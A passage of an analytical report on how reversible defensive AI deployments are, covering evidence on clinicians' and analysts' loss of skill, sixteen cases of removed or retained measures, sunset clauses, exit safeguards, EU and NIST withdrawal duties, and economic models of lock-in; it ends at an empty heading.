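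This is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish result. The experienced doctors found no more with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The margin of error for this group includes a fall to about 23%. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small growths, a count of larger polyps would not show it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could hide a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

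For *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put AI in half of one Japanese hospital's examination rooms and analysed 4,712 examinations from 2021 to 2023. Doctors' detection without AI held steady even while they were still using AI in other rooms, and those who had been good at detection beforehand kept improving. This counts against the suggestion that the harm appears only while doctors alternate between working with and without AI. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and the study team included developers of the software, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* acknowledges.

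The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. Current evidence makes a temporary drop in how well experienced people work without AI plausible, but a permanent drop is unproven.

### Programmers and pilots

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire some skills, which is a different problem from losing skills they already had. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment at Anthropic in which 52 developers worked with an unfamiliar software library. The group with an AI assistant scored on average 17 percentage points lower on a test of understanding than the group without one. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*, developers who left most of the work to the AI struggled, and so did those who kept correcting its output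 without first understanding the problem. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí* reports that developers who asked the AI for explanations did better. The experiment tested people soon after they encountered something new, so it is weak evidence about whether a veteran would forget what she already knew. It is more relevant to a junior analyst who has had an AI assistant since her first day.

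Aviation faced the question of lost skill long before modern AI. In a study published in 2016, Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, flew it less accurately. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The study compared different pilots at one time, so it could not track anyone's decline, but it suggests that a long career does not protect a skill people have stopped using. The US Federal Aviation Administration had already recommended in 2013 that pilots fly by hand more often.

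### The enrichment paradox

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that improving an AI beyond a certain point can make human skill collapse, and that the collapse is practically irreversible. The name comes from ecology, where giving a prey species more food can destabilise both the prey and its predators.

The model follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1. *H* is human skill, and *D* is the share of the work that people delegate to the AI. A third number, *K*, is the AI's ability on the same scale as human skill. If everybody delegates equally, the equations are:

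d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*²(1 − *D*)

In the first equation, people learn at a rate *α* from the work they do themselves, and learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget at a rate *β* in proportion to what they delegate. The constant *ε*, set at 0.01, represents people's ability to start again from no skill, for example through teaching. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (the *γ* term) and when others delegate (the *δ* term).

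As long as *K* is below 1, people can settle at either full skill with no delegation or no skill with full delegation, depending on where they start. The boundary between the two outcomes runs through a saddle point, a combination of skill and delegation at which the pressures balance but a small push can lead to either outcome. Below the boundary, people delegate more, lose skill, and so find the AI even more attractive. With the paper's baseline values and an AI at 0.9, the saddle point is at a skill of about 0.96 with about 6% of the work delegated, so even very capable people could start on the side that leads to full delegation.

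This boundary is different from the paper's main threshold of about 0.85, which is a level of AI ability. In simulations of 100 people, average human skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI's ability was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 when it was 0.85 and to 0.16 when it was 0.90.

Park and colleagues conclude that once skill falls below the saddle point, removing the AI will not restore it on any practical timescale. Their equation does not support this. When the AI is gone, *D* is zero, the forgetting term disappears, and skill grows from any starting level. They report that skill would take about 2,000 time units to climb from zero to 0.5, but solving the equation gives about 92. With their baseline values, full delegation would reduce skill from 0.8 to 0.01 in about 146 units, and people working without AI would regain it in about 105. In the model, skill stays low because people keep delegating,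 so a rollback that actually removed the AI would let skill recover, though slowly.

The model's other claims vary in how much evidence they have behind them.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Learning needs practice and some existing skill, and unused skill fades | Assumption, broadly supported by earlier research |
| Other people's delegation only ever pushes a person to delegate more | Assumption built into the second equation |
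| Doctors' detection skill fades by 2% a week | Fitted to one result, the Polish fall, on the assumption that AI caused all of it |
| Skill collapses when AI ability passes about 0.85 | Simulation; nobody has observed it |
| One AI-free day in five preserves 92% more skill | Simulation; skill rises from 0.159 to 0.305 |

The paper acknowledges that the evidence supports its rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which it calls a hypothesis. It fits the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The fit is close, but the average score across wealthy countries fell by only about 6% in two decades, so the data contain no collapse that could test the threshold. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because people with a skill of 0.305 have lost more than two-thirds of full skill. The paper also cites Haslbeck and Hoermann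 as evidence that pilots retain their manual skills, but they found the opposite.

### A security team without its tools

None of these studies tested security analysts, and the reports of Pentagon staff returning to Excel are anecdotes, so any estimate for a security team has to rely on evidence from other jobs. Suppose analysts once caught 50 of every 100 intrusions unaided and now catch 70 with an AI monitor. If their unaided rate has since fallen by a fifth, as the Polish doctors' did, they will catch only 40 after a rollback. That is 30 fewer than with the monitor, while managers relying on the old rate might expect 20 fewer.

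Security analysts could lose more or less skill than the colonoscopy doctors did. Real intrusions are rare and give analysts little practice, whereas the Polish doctors still found an adenoma in more than a fifth of their unaided examinations. But analysts who investigate the AI's alerts still use part of the skill. Attackers can also choose when analysts have to work without the AI. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, warned that a cyber-attack could suddenly deprive doctors of AI support. An intruder who disabled a company's AI monitor would benefit if its analysts were out of practice, and the analysts would probably perform worst in their first days without it.

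If the Norwegian result carries over, an experienced team should recover. An organisation could then plan a rollback for a quiet period and hire extra analysts for the first few months. But that assumes the same people are still there. If a team of 20 loses 15% of its members each year, only about nine of the original 20 remain after five years. The replacements may never have done the job without AI, so they would have to learn how.

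Few of these uncertainties can be resolved once the AI is in use. The Polish study could measure a drop only because the centres had records from before the AI arrived. A security team that installs a monitor without first measuring its own unaided detection rate will have no baseline for judging the results of later drills, even if it regularly runs them with the monitor switched off.

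## What separated the deployments that were removed from those that stayed

Lost skill is one possible reason why people keep a deployment they could remove, and the earlier cases suggest several others. The table compares sixteen of those cases by what sponsors promised about ending the deployment, what came to depend on it, what happened when somebody tried to remove it, and which layers were removed.

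| Case | Promise about ending | What depended on it | Attempts to end it | Layers that went, and what took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British terrorism act, 1974 | Six months unless renewed | Police practice in terrorism cases | Opponents lost every renewal vote; Parliament replaced it after 26 years | Authority; a permanent law kept most powers |
| US emergency over Iran, 1979 | One year unless renewed | Sanctions and a claims tribunal | No president has tried | None |
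| French state of emergency, 2015 | Ended unless Parliament extended it | Police searches and house arrests | First attempt failed after the Nice attack; ended after two years | Authority; ordinary law kept four powers in narrower form |
| Britain's Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Two years | Little | Most of it expired on time | Authority and function; nothing |
| NSA phone records, 2001 | Expiry dates in the law | Little outside the NSA | Bulk collection ended after 14 years, its successor about three years later | Authority and function; ordinary legal demands |
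| Section 702, 2008 | Expiry dates in the law | The president's briefing and several agencies | The law lapsed after 18 years, but collection continued | Authority, in part |
| TSA checkpoints, 2001 | None | Airports and about 60,000 jobs | Some airports chose contractors; nobody seriously tried to end screening | Supplier, at 20 airports |
| Airport shoe rule, 2006 | None | Nothing | The homeland security secretary ended it after 19 years | Function; other screening continued |
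| PredPol in Los Angeles, 2011 | Began as a test | Little | The police chief dropped it after nine years | Supplier; another method of choosing areas from crime data |
| ShotSpotter in Chicago | Contract with an end date | Police response to gunfire | The mayor let it lapse in 2024 against the council's wishes | Supplier and function; emergency calls |
| Facial recognition in New Orleans | None | Murder investigations | The council banned it in 2020 and allowed it again 19 months later | Authority, for 19 months |
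| French AI cameras, 2023 | Trial until March 2025 | Little | Lapsed for more than eight months, then revived | Authority and function, for those months |
| Michigan's automatic fraud findings, 2013 | None | The agency's search for fraud | Stopped after about two years; redress took nine | The automatic accusations; fraud detection continued under tighter rules |
| CrowdStrike's Falcon, after the 2024 crash | None | Customers' defence against intruders | Few customers left | None for most customers |
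| Kaspersky in the United States | None | About a million customers | A government ban removed it in about 100 days | Supplier; UltraAV and other rivals |
| Claude in the US military, 2024 | Two-year contract | Maven and staff workflows | A presidential order removed it in 220 days | Supplier; OpenAI, Google and xAI |

Only five of the sixteen functions were ended and have not been restored: the British pandemic powers, the phone records, the shoe rule, ShotSpotter in Chicago and, in part, the Michigan system. Most of the other changes replaced a law or a supplier while the work continued.

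### Explanations that fit only some of the cases

Most of the removals needed a decision from only one person or agency. A cabinet secretary ended the shoe rule, a police chief dropped PredPol, and Chicago's mayor let the ShotSpotter contract lapse. The NSA shut down its second phone records system itself. Removal took longer and followed a scandal when the decision belonged to a legislature or a court, as with the original phone records programme and the Michigan system. The Iran emergency contradicts this explanation, because eight presidents could have ended it alone and none did. The power to act alone also makes a removal easier to reverse. President Trump restored the border emergency that President Biden had ended.

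Independent measurement of their value seems to explain why the NSA's two programmes had different outcomes after the oversight board reviewed them. Measurement had little influence in the other cases. French legislators extended the camera trial despite its patchy results, Los Angeles ended PredPol without knowing whether it worked, and the United States ended the shoe rule before its scanners could replace it. Most evaluators also lack the oversight board's access to classified files.

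Customers could remove some suppliers quickly partly because they had substitutes ready. The Pentagon tested other models while Claude was still running, and Kaspersky's customers could choose from many antivirus products. Falcon's customers also had alternatives, but most of them stayed. When people ended a function altogether, they usually had no equivalent ready, which is partly true by definition, since a good substitute keeps the function going. For anyone buying an AI monitor, having a second product therefore makes it easier to drop the first but not to do without AI monitoring.

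Governments dropped most pandemic rules as the disease became less dangerous, which suggests that measures end when the threat does. The clearest exception is Britain, where Parliament made counterterrorism powers permanent after the Good Friday agreement. The NSA, by contrast, stopped collecting phone records in bulk even though terrorists had attacked Paris about two weeks earlier, in November 2015.

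Whether an organisation depended on a deployment for its income or budget didn't reliably separate the deployments that stayed from those that were removed. Such organisations have a reason to defend a deployment, as TSA, CrowdStrike and the intelligence agencies did. But the makers of PredPol and ShotSpotter also had income at stake, and they lost Los Angeles and Chicago, respectively, as customers. The shoe rule lasted 19 years although no organisation depended on it. Lewis's count of terminated agencies also shows that staff and a budget don't guarantee survival.

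The hardest explanation to test is that tools could be removed where staff had kept the skills to work without them. French camera operators went back to watching screens and Chicago officers to answering calls, and no removal in the table failed because people had forgotten how to work without the tool. This is only weakly reassuring, because most of these tools did a small part of their users' work, and Claude, which did much more, had replacements ready.

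No single factor explains every case in the table. The smoothest removals happened where an official wanted the deployment removed, had the authority to order it, and either expected to lose little or had a replacement ready. A company's head of security could probably meet these conditions when replacing one AI monitor with another, but not when giving up AI monitoring altogether.

### What sixteen cases can't show

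Measures that survive for decades attract more attention than measures that end quietly. Suppose governments adopt 1,000 measures and later drop 900 of them. If writers describe half of the survivors and 2% of the rest, readers will know of 50 that survived and 18 that ended. Nearly three-quarters of those will be survivors, although only a tenth of the measures survived. The removals in the table probably suffer from a similar bias, since a contested removal makes news and an easy one doesn't. Both biases make rollback look harder than it is. People may also never attempt the hardest removals, which would make rollback look easier than it is.

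Sixteen cases are also too few to separate six explanations. Each explanation either applies to a case or doesn't, so there are 64 possible combinations, and the cases can cover at most a quarter of them. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, campaigners in Los Angeles would say that the police kept predictive policing after dropping PredPol, while the department would say that it had changed its method.

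A measure that stays in place is evidence that rollback is hard only if it isn't useful. This excludes famous survivors such as Section 702 and Falcon, but includes the bulk collection of phone records in its last years and the detection of abandoned objects at the French railway.

Lewis avoided much of this problem by listing agencies from their creation, including forgotten ones. Researchers could do the same for AI deployments. American civilian agencies publish lists of their AI uses, including some they have retired, but the defence and intelligence agencies, which run many of the relevant systems, are exempt.

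### How sunset clauses have worked

Anti-terrorism laws offer the best evidence about sunset clauses, because many of those passed after 2001 included one. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) cites an international study by the constitutional scholar John Finn, who concluded that anti-terrorism laws with these clauses very rarely expire.

Australia has one of the longest records for a single expiry clause. In 2003 Parliament let ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, question people under compulsion and hold them for up to seven days. According to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 3, 2025-26* (2025), the government did not want an expiry date but accepted a three-year limit to win the opposition's votes. Parliament extended the powers in 2006, 2014, 2018, 2019 and 2020. The first extension lasted ten years, although a parliamentary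 committee had recommended five. According to the Parliament of Australia, a sixth extension passed on 4 September 2025, three days before the powers would have lapsed, and moved the expiry date to 7 March 2027. A second government bill would remove the expiry date. The lower house passed it in February 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to Green Left's *ASIO’s compulsory questioning powers to be made permanent*.

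*The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) traces what Parliament did with the reviews that came with the sunset clause. In 2012 Bret Walker, the independent monitor of security legislation, found no real or hypothetical situation that required detention. By then ASIO had never asked for a warrant to detain anyone. Walker thought the questioning power was effective and recommended keeping it, with nine improvements. Parliament adopted three, and only one of them restricted the power, by stopping officers from killing a person who was trying to avoid custody. In 2014 Parliament extended the whole scheme early, including detention, and ordered Walker's successor to review it again. Blackbourn and McGarrity argued that several overlapping reviews would let politicians pick whichever recommendations they liked.

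They were too pessimistic about detention, since the reviews did eventually lead to its removal. The Strategist's *ASIO’s compulsory questioning powers could be permanent and broader* reports that in 2018 a parliamentary committee recommended replacing the scheme, and that detention warrants ended in 2020. But it took 17 years to remove a power that ASIO had apparently never needed, eight of them after Walker's report. The 2020 law that ended the warrants also extended compulsory questioning to espionage and foreign interference.

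British renewals of counter-terrorism powers were often perfunctory. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, a page from a research project on counter-terrorism reviews, describes most of the debates as poorly attended. Molloy and colleagues report that only four members of the House of Lords spoke in 2003 on whether to renew the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects, and one of them was the minister who had proposed it. They also report that thirteen members of the House of Commons attended the first renewal debate on the law that replaced it. Indefinite detention ended because of a ruling by the country's highest court in December 2004, not because of a renewal vote.

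*Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (PSA Parliaments, 2016) reports that in 2016 a Commons committee spent 32 minutes on whether to renew for five years the Home Secretary's power to restrict the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects. The full House then approved the renewal without debate. The article also warns against counting every renewal as a failure. The Home Secretary had imposed six new sets of restrictions in the previous three months, so the government evidently found the power useful. It may have been right, but half an hour was hardly enough for legislators to check. A paper announced in PSA Parliaments' *Do sunset clauses work?* (2016) examined two Australian and three British laws and concluded that their sunset clauses did not enable parliament to hold the government to account.

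Temporary powers do sometimes expire. In 2007, Canada's House of Commons voted against extending two powers from the country's 2001 anti-terrorism law, preventive arrest and compulsory questioning before a judge, and they lapsed. Parliament restored them in April 2013, days after the Boston Marathon bombing.

### Whether a sunset clause does more harm than good

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that sunset clauses make things worse because legislators who worry about a harsh law vote for it when it is temporary, and later reviews then fail to correct it. In Berman's account, supporters of the clauses wrongly expect the crisis atmosphere to have passed by the expiry date and underestimate the president's control over counter-terrorism policy.

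This argument depends on what legislators would have done without the clause. If they would have passed the same law permanently, even a poor review is a gain, but if they would have rejected or softened it, the clause left them worse off. The Australian record partly supports Berman. Before agreeing to the expiry date, Parliament had already forced the government to abandon indefinite detention and the questioning of children as young as ten, so its members could win concessions by refusing to pass the bill. They might have won further concessions on detention by continuing to refuse.

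The case for sunset clauses rests largely on the American phone records programme. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* argues that the expiry date forced Congress to settle a controversy that might otherwise have continued while the programme stayed in place. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, accepts that security powers tend to expand and become entrenched, but sees value in making legislators debate and revise them regularly. The changes to Section 702 fit this view, since Congress kept the programme but used successive renewals to restrict how the FBI searches the data.

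### What made a review real

Finn argues that people should judge sunset clauses by the information and debate they produce, not by how many laws expire, but legislators often got little information or debate. Forcese (2008), in *Fixing the Deficiencies in Parliamentary Review of Anti-terrorism Law*, found that Canadian legislators lacked the time, the resources and sometimes the inclination to review their law properly. Lynch (2012), in *The Impact of Post-Enactment Review on Anti-Terrorism Laws*, compared Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain and found that reviews often had only muted success.

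Governments can also withhold the information a review needs. The surveillance court's ruling criticising the Section 702 search filters stayed secret through the renewal debate of autumn 2026. The government issued seven fact sheets about the programme in the month of the ruling, and none mentioned the court's findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

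Molloy and colleagues recommend that a law state exactly what expires and when, what the review must examine, who will carry it out and by what date. These changes are easy to make, but one of their examples suggests they won't be enough. They praise the British law on restricting suspects for requiring an independent reviewer to report to Parliament every year, yet the Commons committee renewed that law after 32 minutes.

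The phone records review had more influence because it followed a leak and gave a clear verdict that the public could read. An organisation that runs defensive AI can't count on a scandal, but it can commit to a pass mark before deployment, which the French Parliament failed to do. A failed test is hard to ignore even in a short debate.

Reviewing everything regularly is expensive. Molloy and colleagues cite a 1990 survey which found that 12 American states had stopped scheduled reviews of their agencies because of the cost, the lobbying and the small number of closures. Automatic expiry works better for routine rules, because few people defend a forgotten regulation and nobody fears an attack when it lapses. Most Australian regulations lapse after ten years unless the government renews or exempts them, and a review found that the system worked well overall.

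### Safeguards that make removal cheaper

Using several suppliers is the safeguard with the best evidence, although most of that evidence comes from one case. The Pentagon had no backup for Claude at the start of 2026 and had to prepare one during a war.

The value of a standby supplier can be put roughly. It is worth paying for if

*S* < *p* × *T* × *G*

where *S* is the yearly cost of keeping it ready, *p* is the yearly chance of having to drop the main supplier, *T* is the number of months of delay that the standby avoids, and *G* is the cost of each month. With a 5% chance, 12 months and $2 million a month, the organisation should pay up to $1.2 million a year. A small hospital faces much smaller losses and might find the standby too expensive. It should also check that the two products don't rely on the same underlying AI model, since withdrawing that model would disable both.

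Standard interfaces reduce the work of connecting a replacement. Microsoft's new platform for security products provides one, but it took 28 months and doesn't yet cover some functions. Its benefit for customers who want to switch is still unproven. With a common interface, Palantir would still have had to rebuild its Maven workflows. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers with no more than two months' notice. This should make it easier to move data, but not to retrain the people who use it.

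Teams lose some protection during shut-off drills. Suppose the team that catches 70 of every 100 intrusions with its AI monitor and 40 without it faces 100 intrusions a year and works unaided one day a month. About three intrusions will fall on drill days, and the team will miss roughly one more a year than it would without drills. It can avoid most of this loss by leaving the monitor on and showing its alerts only to a supervisor, who steps in when the analysts miss something.

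The evidence that drills preserve skill is mixed. Recent practice seemed to help airline pilots, but the Polish doctors were still doing many colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. Drills are more certain to show managers how well their staff can work without the system. Few organisations know this, though it accounts for much of the difficulty of removing the system.

A funded exit plan covers the part of the reversal cost that an organisation can pay in advance. If replacing a monitor would cost $600,000, an organisation could set aside $120,000 a year over a five-year contract. American law requires owners of nuclear power stations to save for dismantling them. Many public agencies can't easily save like this because their unspent money expires at the end of the budget period. Since January 2025, an EU regulation on digital resilience has required banks and insurers to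 have tested exit plans for the outside technology that their critical work relies on, but it is too new to show whether the plans work. Money also can't replace the protection lost during the changeover, and a plan soon goes out of date if nobody updates it as the system changes.

### Duties to withdraw AI systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed legal duties to withdraw AI. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can stop them safely. If a system breaks the rules, its maker must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must suspend a system when they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. National authorities can also order its withdrawal.

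An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, including some policing and welfare decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are largely exempt until their makers significantly change the design, but systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

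The act also won't cover much of defensive AI. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and under its preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. A European welfare agency that used a system like Michigan's to reclaim benefits would have these duties, but a company with an intrusion monitor generally would not, and neither would an army with a platform like Maven. The duties apply to systems that break the rules or prove dangerous, and do little about a lawful system that works as designed but was a mistake to deploy.

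The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, also covers defensive systems. It recommends that organisations have procedures for retiring AI safely, make particular people responsible for deactivating a system that doesn't perform as intended, and plan for the failure of outside suppliers. Following it mainly takes staff time. It is voluntary, and NIST can't penalise anyone who ignores it, but a Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies some incentive to follow it by letting them cite compliance as a defence. Neither the framework nor the AI Act requires an organisation to test whether its staff could do the work without the system.

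## Can many reversible steps add up to an irreversible change?

Each removal compared so far involved a single measure. Gradual defence would involve many systems added over years, with later ones relying on earlier ones. An example with invented numbers shows how people could become unwilling to undo the result, even though they could have undone each step when they took it.

### Ten systems and one fault

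An organisation adds defensive AI systems one at a time. Removing a system costs 1 unit on the day the organisation adds it. Each later system that relies on it raises that cost by 0.5, because somebody would have to rebuild the later system to work without it. If all the later systems rely on the first, the reversal cost of the first of *n* systems is

*R* = 1 + 0.5(*n* − 1)

Suppose the first system is an intrusion monitor with a fault that will do 3 units of harm if the monitor stays in place.

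| Number of systems | Cost of removing the monitor | The same with standard interfaces | Cost of removing the newest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 21 | 11 | 3 | 1 |

Once there are five systems, removing the monitor costs as much as the fault does, so removal is no longer worthwhile. With ten systems, removing the monitor costs 5.5. The newest system always costs 1 to remove, so managers can truthfully describe each addition as reversible, even though removing the oldest system to get rid of a fault may no longer be worthwhile.

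Standard interfaces, which let the organisation swap one component without rebuilding the others, might cut the extra cost per system from 0.5 to 0.1. Removal would then be worthwhile until there are 21 systems. If the organisation adds one system every three months, the interfaces would extend the time it has to find the fault from one year to five.

This build-up matters most for moderate mistakes. If the fault did 100 units of harm, removal would be worthwhile until there were 199 systems. The loss from a moderate mistake is also limited. An organisation that removes the monitor at once loses 1 unit, and one that never removes it loses 3, so the later systems add at most 2 units to the loss. If the monitor had a 10% chance of such a fault, the later systems would need to bring only 0.2 units of benefit in total to justify the lost flexibility.

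The organisation could also remove the systems in reverse order. Each is then the newest when it is removed, so removing all ten costs 10. If every system relies on all the earlier ones, removing them oldest first would cost 32.5, so reverse order is a good way to dismantle everything. But if the only fault is in the oldest system, reverse order costs 10 instead of 5.5, and the organisation loses nine good systems. If each of those is worth 2 units a year, it gives up 18 units for every year without them, and then has to pay to reinstall them.

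In this example, a single owner knows how bad the fault is, the costs are predictable, and new systems arrive on their own. Economists and lawyers have studied what happens when these assumptions fail.

### Arthur's increasing returns

Some technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. In Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur imagined two such technologies, A and B, and two types of buyer who arrive in random order. One type prefers A and the other prefers B. A buyer who prefers A gets

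*a* + *r* × *n*<sub>A</sub> from A, or *b* + *r* × *n*<sub>B</sub> from B

where *a* is larger than *b*, *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers who have already chosen each technology, and *r* is the value that each earlier adopter adds. This buyer will choose B anyway once

*n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub> > (*a* − *b*)/*r*

If a buyer values A 4 units more than B, and each earlier adopter adds 0.5 units to a technology's value, that buyer will choose B once it is more than 8 adopters ahead. From then on, buyers who prefer A and buyers who prefer B both choose B, so its lead keeps growing. Chance decides which technology reaches this threshold, because an early run of buyers who happen to prefer B can push it past. B may win even if A would have served everyone better in the long run.

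Small subsidies stop working after that point. When B is 20 adopters ahead, even a buyer who prefers A gains 6 units more from B, and at 40 ahead, the buyer gains 16 more. But Arthur also finds that the two technologies can share the market if the benefits of extra adopters eventually level off.

Unlike the example, Arthur's model includes the effect of other people's choices. A security supplier that learns from attacks on all its customers plausibly has increasing returns, and its early lead might come from one large contract. But Arthur's buyers choose once and never switch, so the model explains why new buyers choose what earlier buyers chose, but explains little about how hard it would be for existing users to leave.

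Increasing returns make it hard for one user to switch alone, but a government or an industry body may sometimes be able to move everybody at once. In Arthur's simplest illustration, once drivers on an island have settled on one side of the road, small inducements to individual drivers would achieve nothing. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right on one day in September 1967. *Path dependence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of economic history, explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use it. Yet in 1886 railways across the American South changed the gauge of thousands of miles of track in about two days.

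### When keeping a mistake is sensible

Two other economists, Liebowitz and Margolis, doubt that markets often get stuck with a worse technology. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) distinguishes three kinds of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects that do no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly in a way that nobody could have known at the time. In the third, people knew of a better option that they could have reached, and failed to take it. Only this last kind, which they call third-degree path dependence, is a real failure, and they think it is rare because anyone who knows of a better technology can usually profit by bringing others over to it. The owner of the better technology could, for example, subsidise the first adopters and recover the money from later ones.

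Their main evidence is the contest between the Beta and VHS home video formats, which other writers had used as an example of a worse product winning. Sony's Beta had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Then in 1977 RCA began selling a VHS machine that could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Beta. The formats were otherwise very similar, and buyers cared about recording time. Beta's early lead did not lock buyers in, and the winner was better at what most of them wanted.

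By this standard, an organisation that keeps its faulty monitor with ten systems built on it is behaving sensibly, since 5.5 is more than 3. If nobody could have found the fault earlier, the organisation was unlucky. If managers knew of the fault when there were three systems and kept building on the monitor, they made an avoidable mistake well before removal stopped being worthwhile.

The argument works less well for governments. It relies on somebody being able to profit from fixing a bad arrangement, and nobody can collect the gain from removing a bad police watch list. The people it wrongly flags can't pay the police to drop it. Liebowitz and Margolis also include the cost of organising people in the cost of a change, so they count a bad arrangement as efficient if people can't escape it because organising them is too expensive. That may be reasonable in economics, but the difficulty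 of organising is part of the problem for anyone who wants to know whether people will correct their mistakes.

### What waiting and flexibility are worth

People also keep a losing system because things might improve. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that firms often stay in business for long periods while losing money, and wait to invest until prices are well above their costs. In the standard theory without uncertainty, a firm with running cost *w*, entry cost *k*, exit cost *l* and interest rate *i* should

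enter when the price is above *w* + *ik*, and leave when it is below *w* − *il*

With a running cost of 100, an entry cost of 200, an exit cost of 100 and interest of 5%, a firm enters when the price is above 110 and leaves when it is below 95. Between those prices, firms neither enter nor leave. Dixit showed that uncertainty widens this gap, often by a lot, because a firm that leaves today may have to pay to come back later.

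An organisation can keep a faulty monitor in place by the same reasoning. Suppose there are three systems, so removing the monitor costs 2, and the 3 units of harm are spread evenly over six years. The supplier has a 50% chance of finding a complete repair within a year. Waiting that year causes 0.5 units of harm, and there is a 50% chance that the organisation must still remove the monitor at a cost of 2. The expected total is 1.5, so waiting is better than removing the monitor now.

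But if the organisation adds two more systems during that year, the removal will cost 3, while only 2.5 units of harm remain, so without a repair it will keep the faulty monitor. Waiting still had the lower average cost, at 1.75, but half the time it leaves the fault in place permanently, even though nobody was careless or stubborn.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should develop a natural area if it could never restore the area and would learn more about its value later. They showed that the expected benefits of development should count for less than usual, even if the society doesn't mind taking risks, because development removes the option of preserving the area.

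A simplified version shows how to price that option for a defensive system. Let *X* be what the system will turn out to be worth and *R* the cost of removing it. If people can remove it once they know *X*, the ability to do so is worth

E[max(*X*, −*R*)] − E[*X*]

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. If a system has a 60% chance of being worth 4 and a 40% chance of doing 5 units of harm, it is worth 0.4 on average. If removal costs 1, the average rises to 2.0, so the ability to remove the system is worth 1.6. If five later systems come to rely on it, removal costs 3.5 and that ability is worth only 0.6. Once removal costs 5 it is worth nothing.

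An organisation can use this calculation, but not the original example, to work out how much to spend in advance on keeping a system removable. The calculation does not always favour waiting, because leaving out a defence also destroys an option if that defence would have prevented an attack that does permanent damage.

### How small decisions lead to the next one

In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn described how many small decisions can lead to an outcome that nobody chose. His example was the railway that served Ithaca, New York, where he lived. It was the one reliable way out of town in bad weather, but on most days people preferred to drive, fly or take the bus, and the railway lost its passenger service because too few bought tickets. Each traveller decided about one journey at a time. Nobody asked them whether they would pay something to keep the railway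 available, and Kahn thought they might have said yes.

A security team can lose the ability to read logs by hand in the same way, as managers save money by leaving vacancies unfilled and canceling training courses. In Kahn's account, unlike the example, the loss comes from decisions about something else, so a manager who checked how hard each new system would be to roll back could still miss the loss.

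In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh asked how accepting one policy can make people more likely to accept a further one they would now reject. He argued that slippery-slope arguments, which many people dismiss as a fallacy, can be sound if a specific mechanism connects the two steps. Street cameras were among his examples.

| Mechanism | How one step helps the next | Possible example from the earlier cases |
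|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Equipment for one purpose makes another purpose cheap | AI analysis of footage from existing French cameras |
| Changed attitudes | People take a legal practice to be an acceptable one | Americans who saw that elections had survived wartime controls |
| Tolerance of small changes | Each change seems too minor to fight | Successive extensions of the French camera trial |
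| New political power | The first step creates or strengthens a group that wants the second | The French mayor who wants his town's AI cameras back |
| Momentum | A victory makes the next step look inevitable | None is clear |

One step can lead to another by lowering its cost. Suppose a city council values face recognition at 4 units, the software costs 1 and the cameras cost 10. The council would not pay 11 for something worth 4. But once it has bought cameras for another reason, it only has to pay 1 to add face recognition. Residents who want cameras but fear face recognition therefore have some reason to oppose the cameras, or to demand a legal ban on face recognition first.

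In the worked example, new systems arrive for no particular reason, but Volokh describes mechanisms by which one may lead to another. If each system has a 50% chance of leading to one more, the first leads to one further system on average. If these mechanisms raise the chance to 80%, the average rises to four, just enough to make the faulty monitor not worth removing.

A mechanism can operate without leading to the final step, though. France has kept the ban on facial recognition in its camera trial through every extension so far. A first step can also make the next less likely by meeting the demand for it, as when a city satisfied with ordinary cameras sees no need for anything more.

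### When users stop checking

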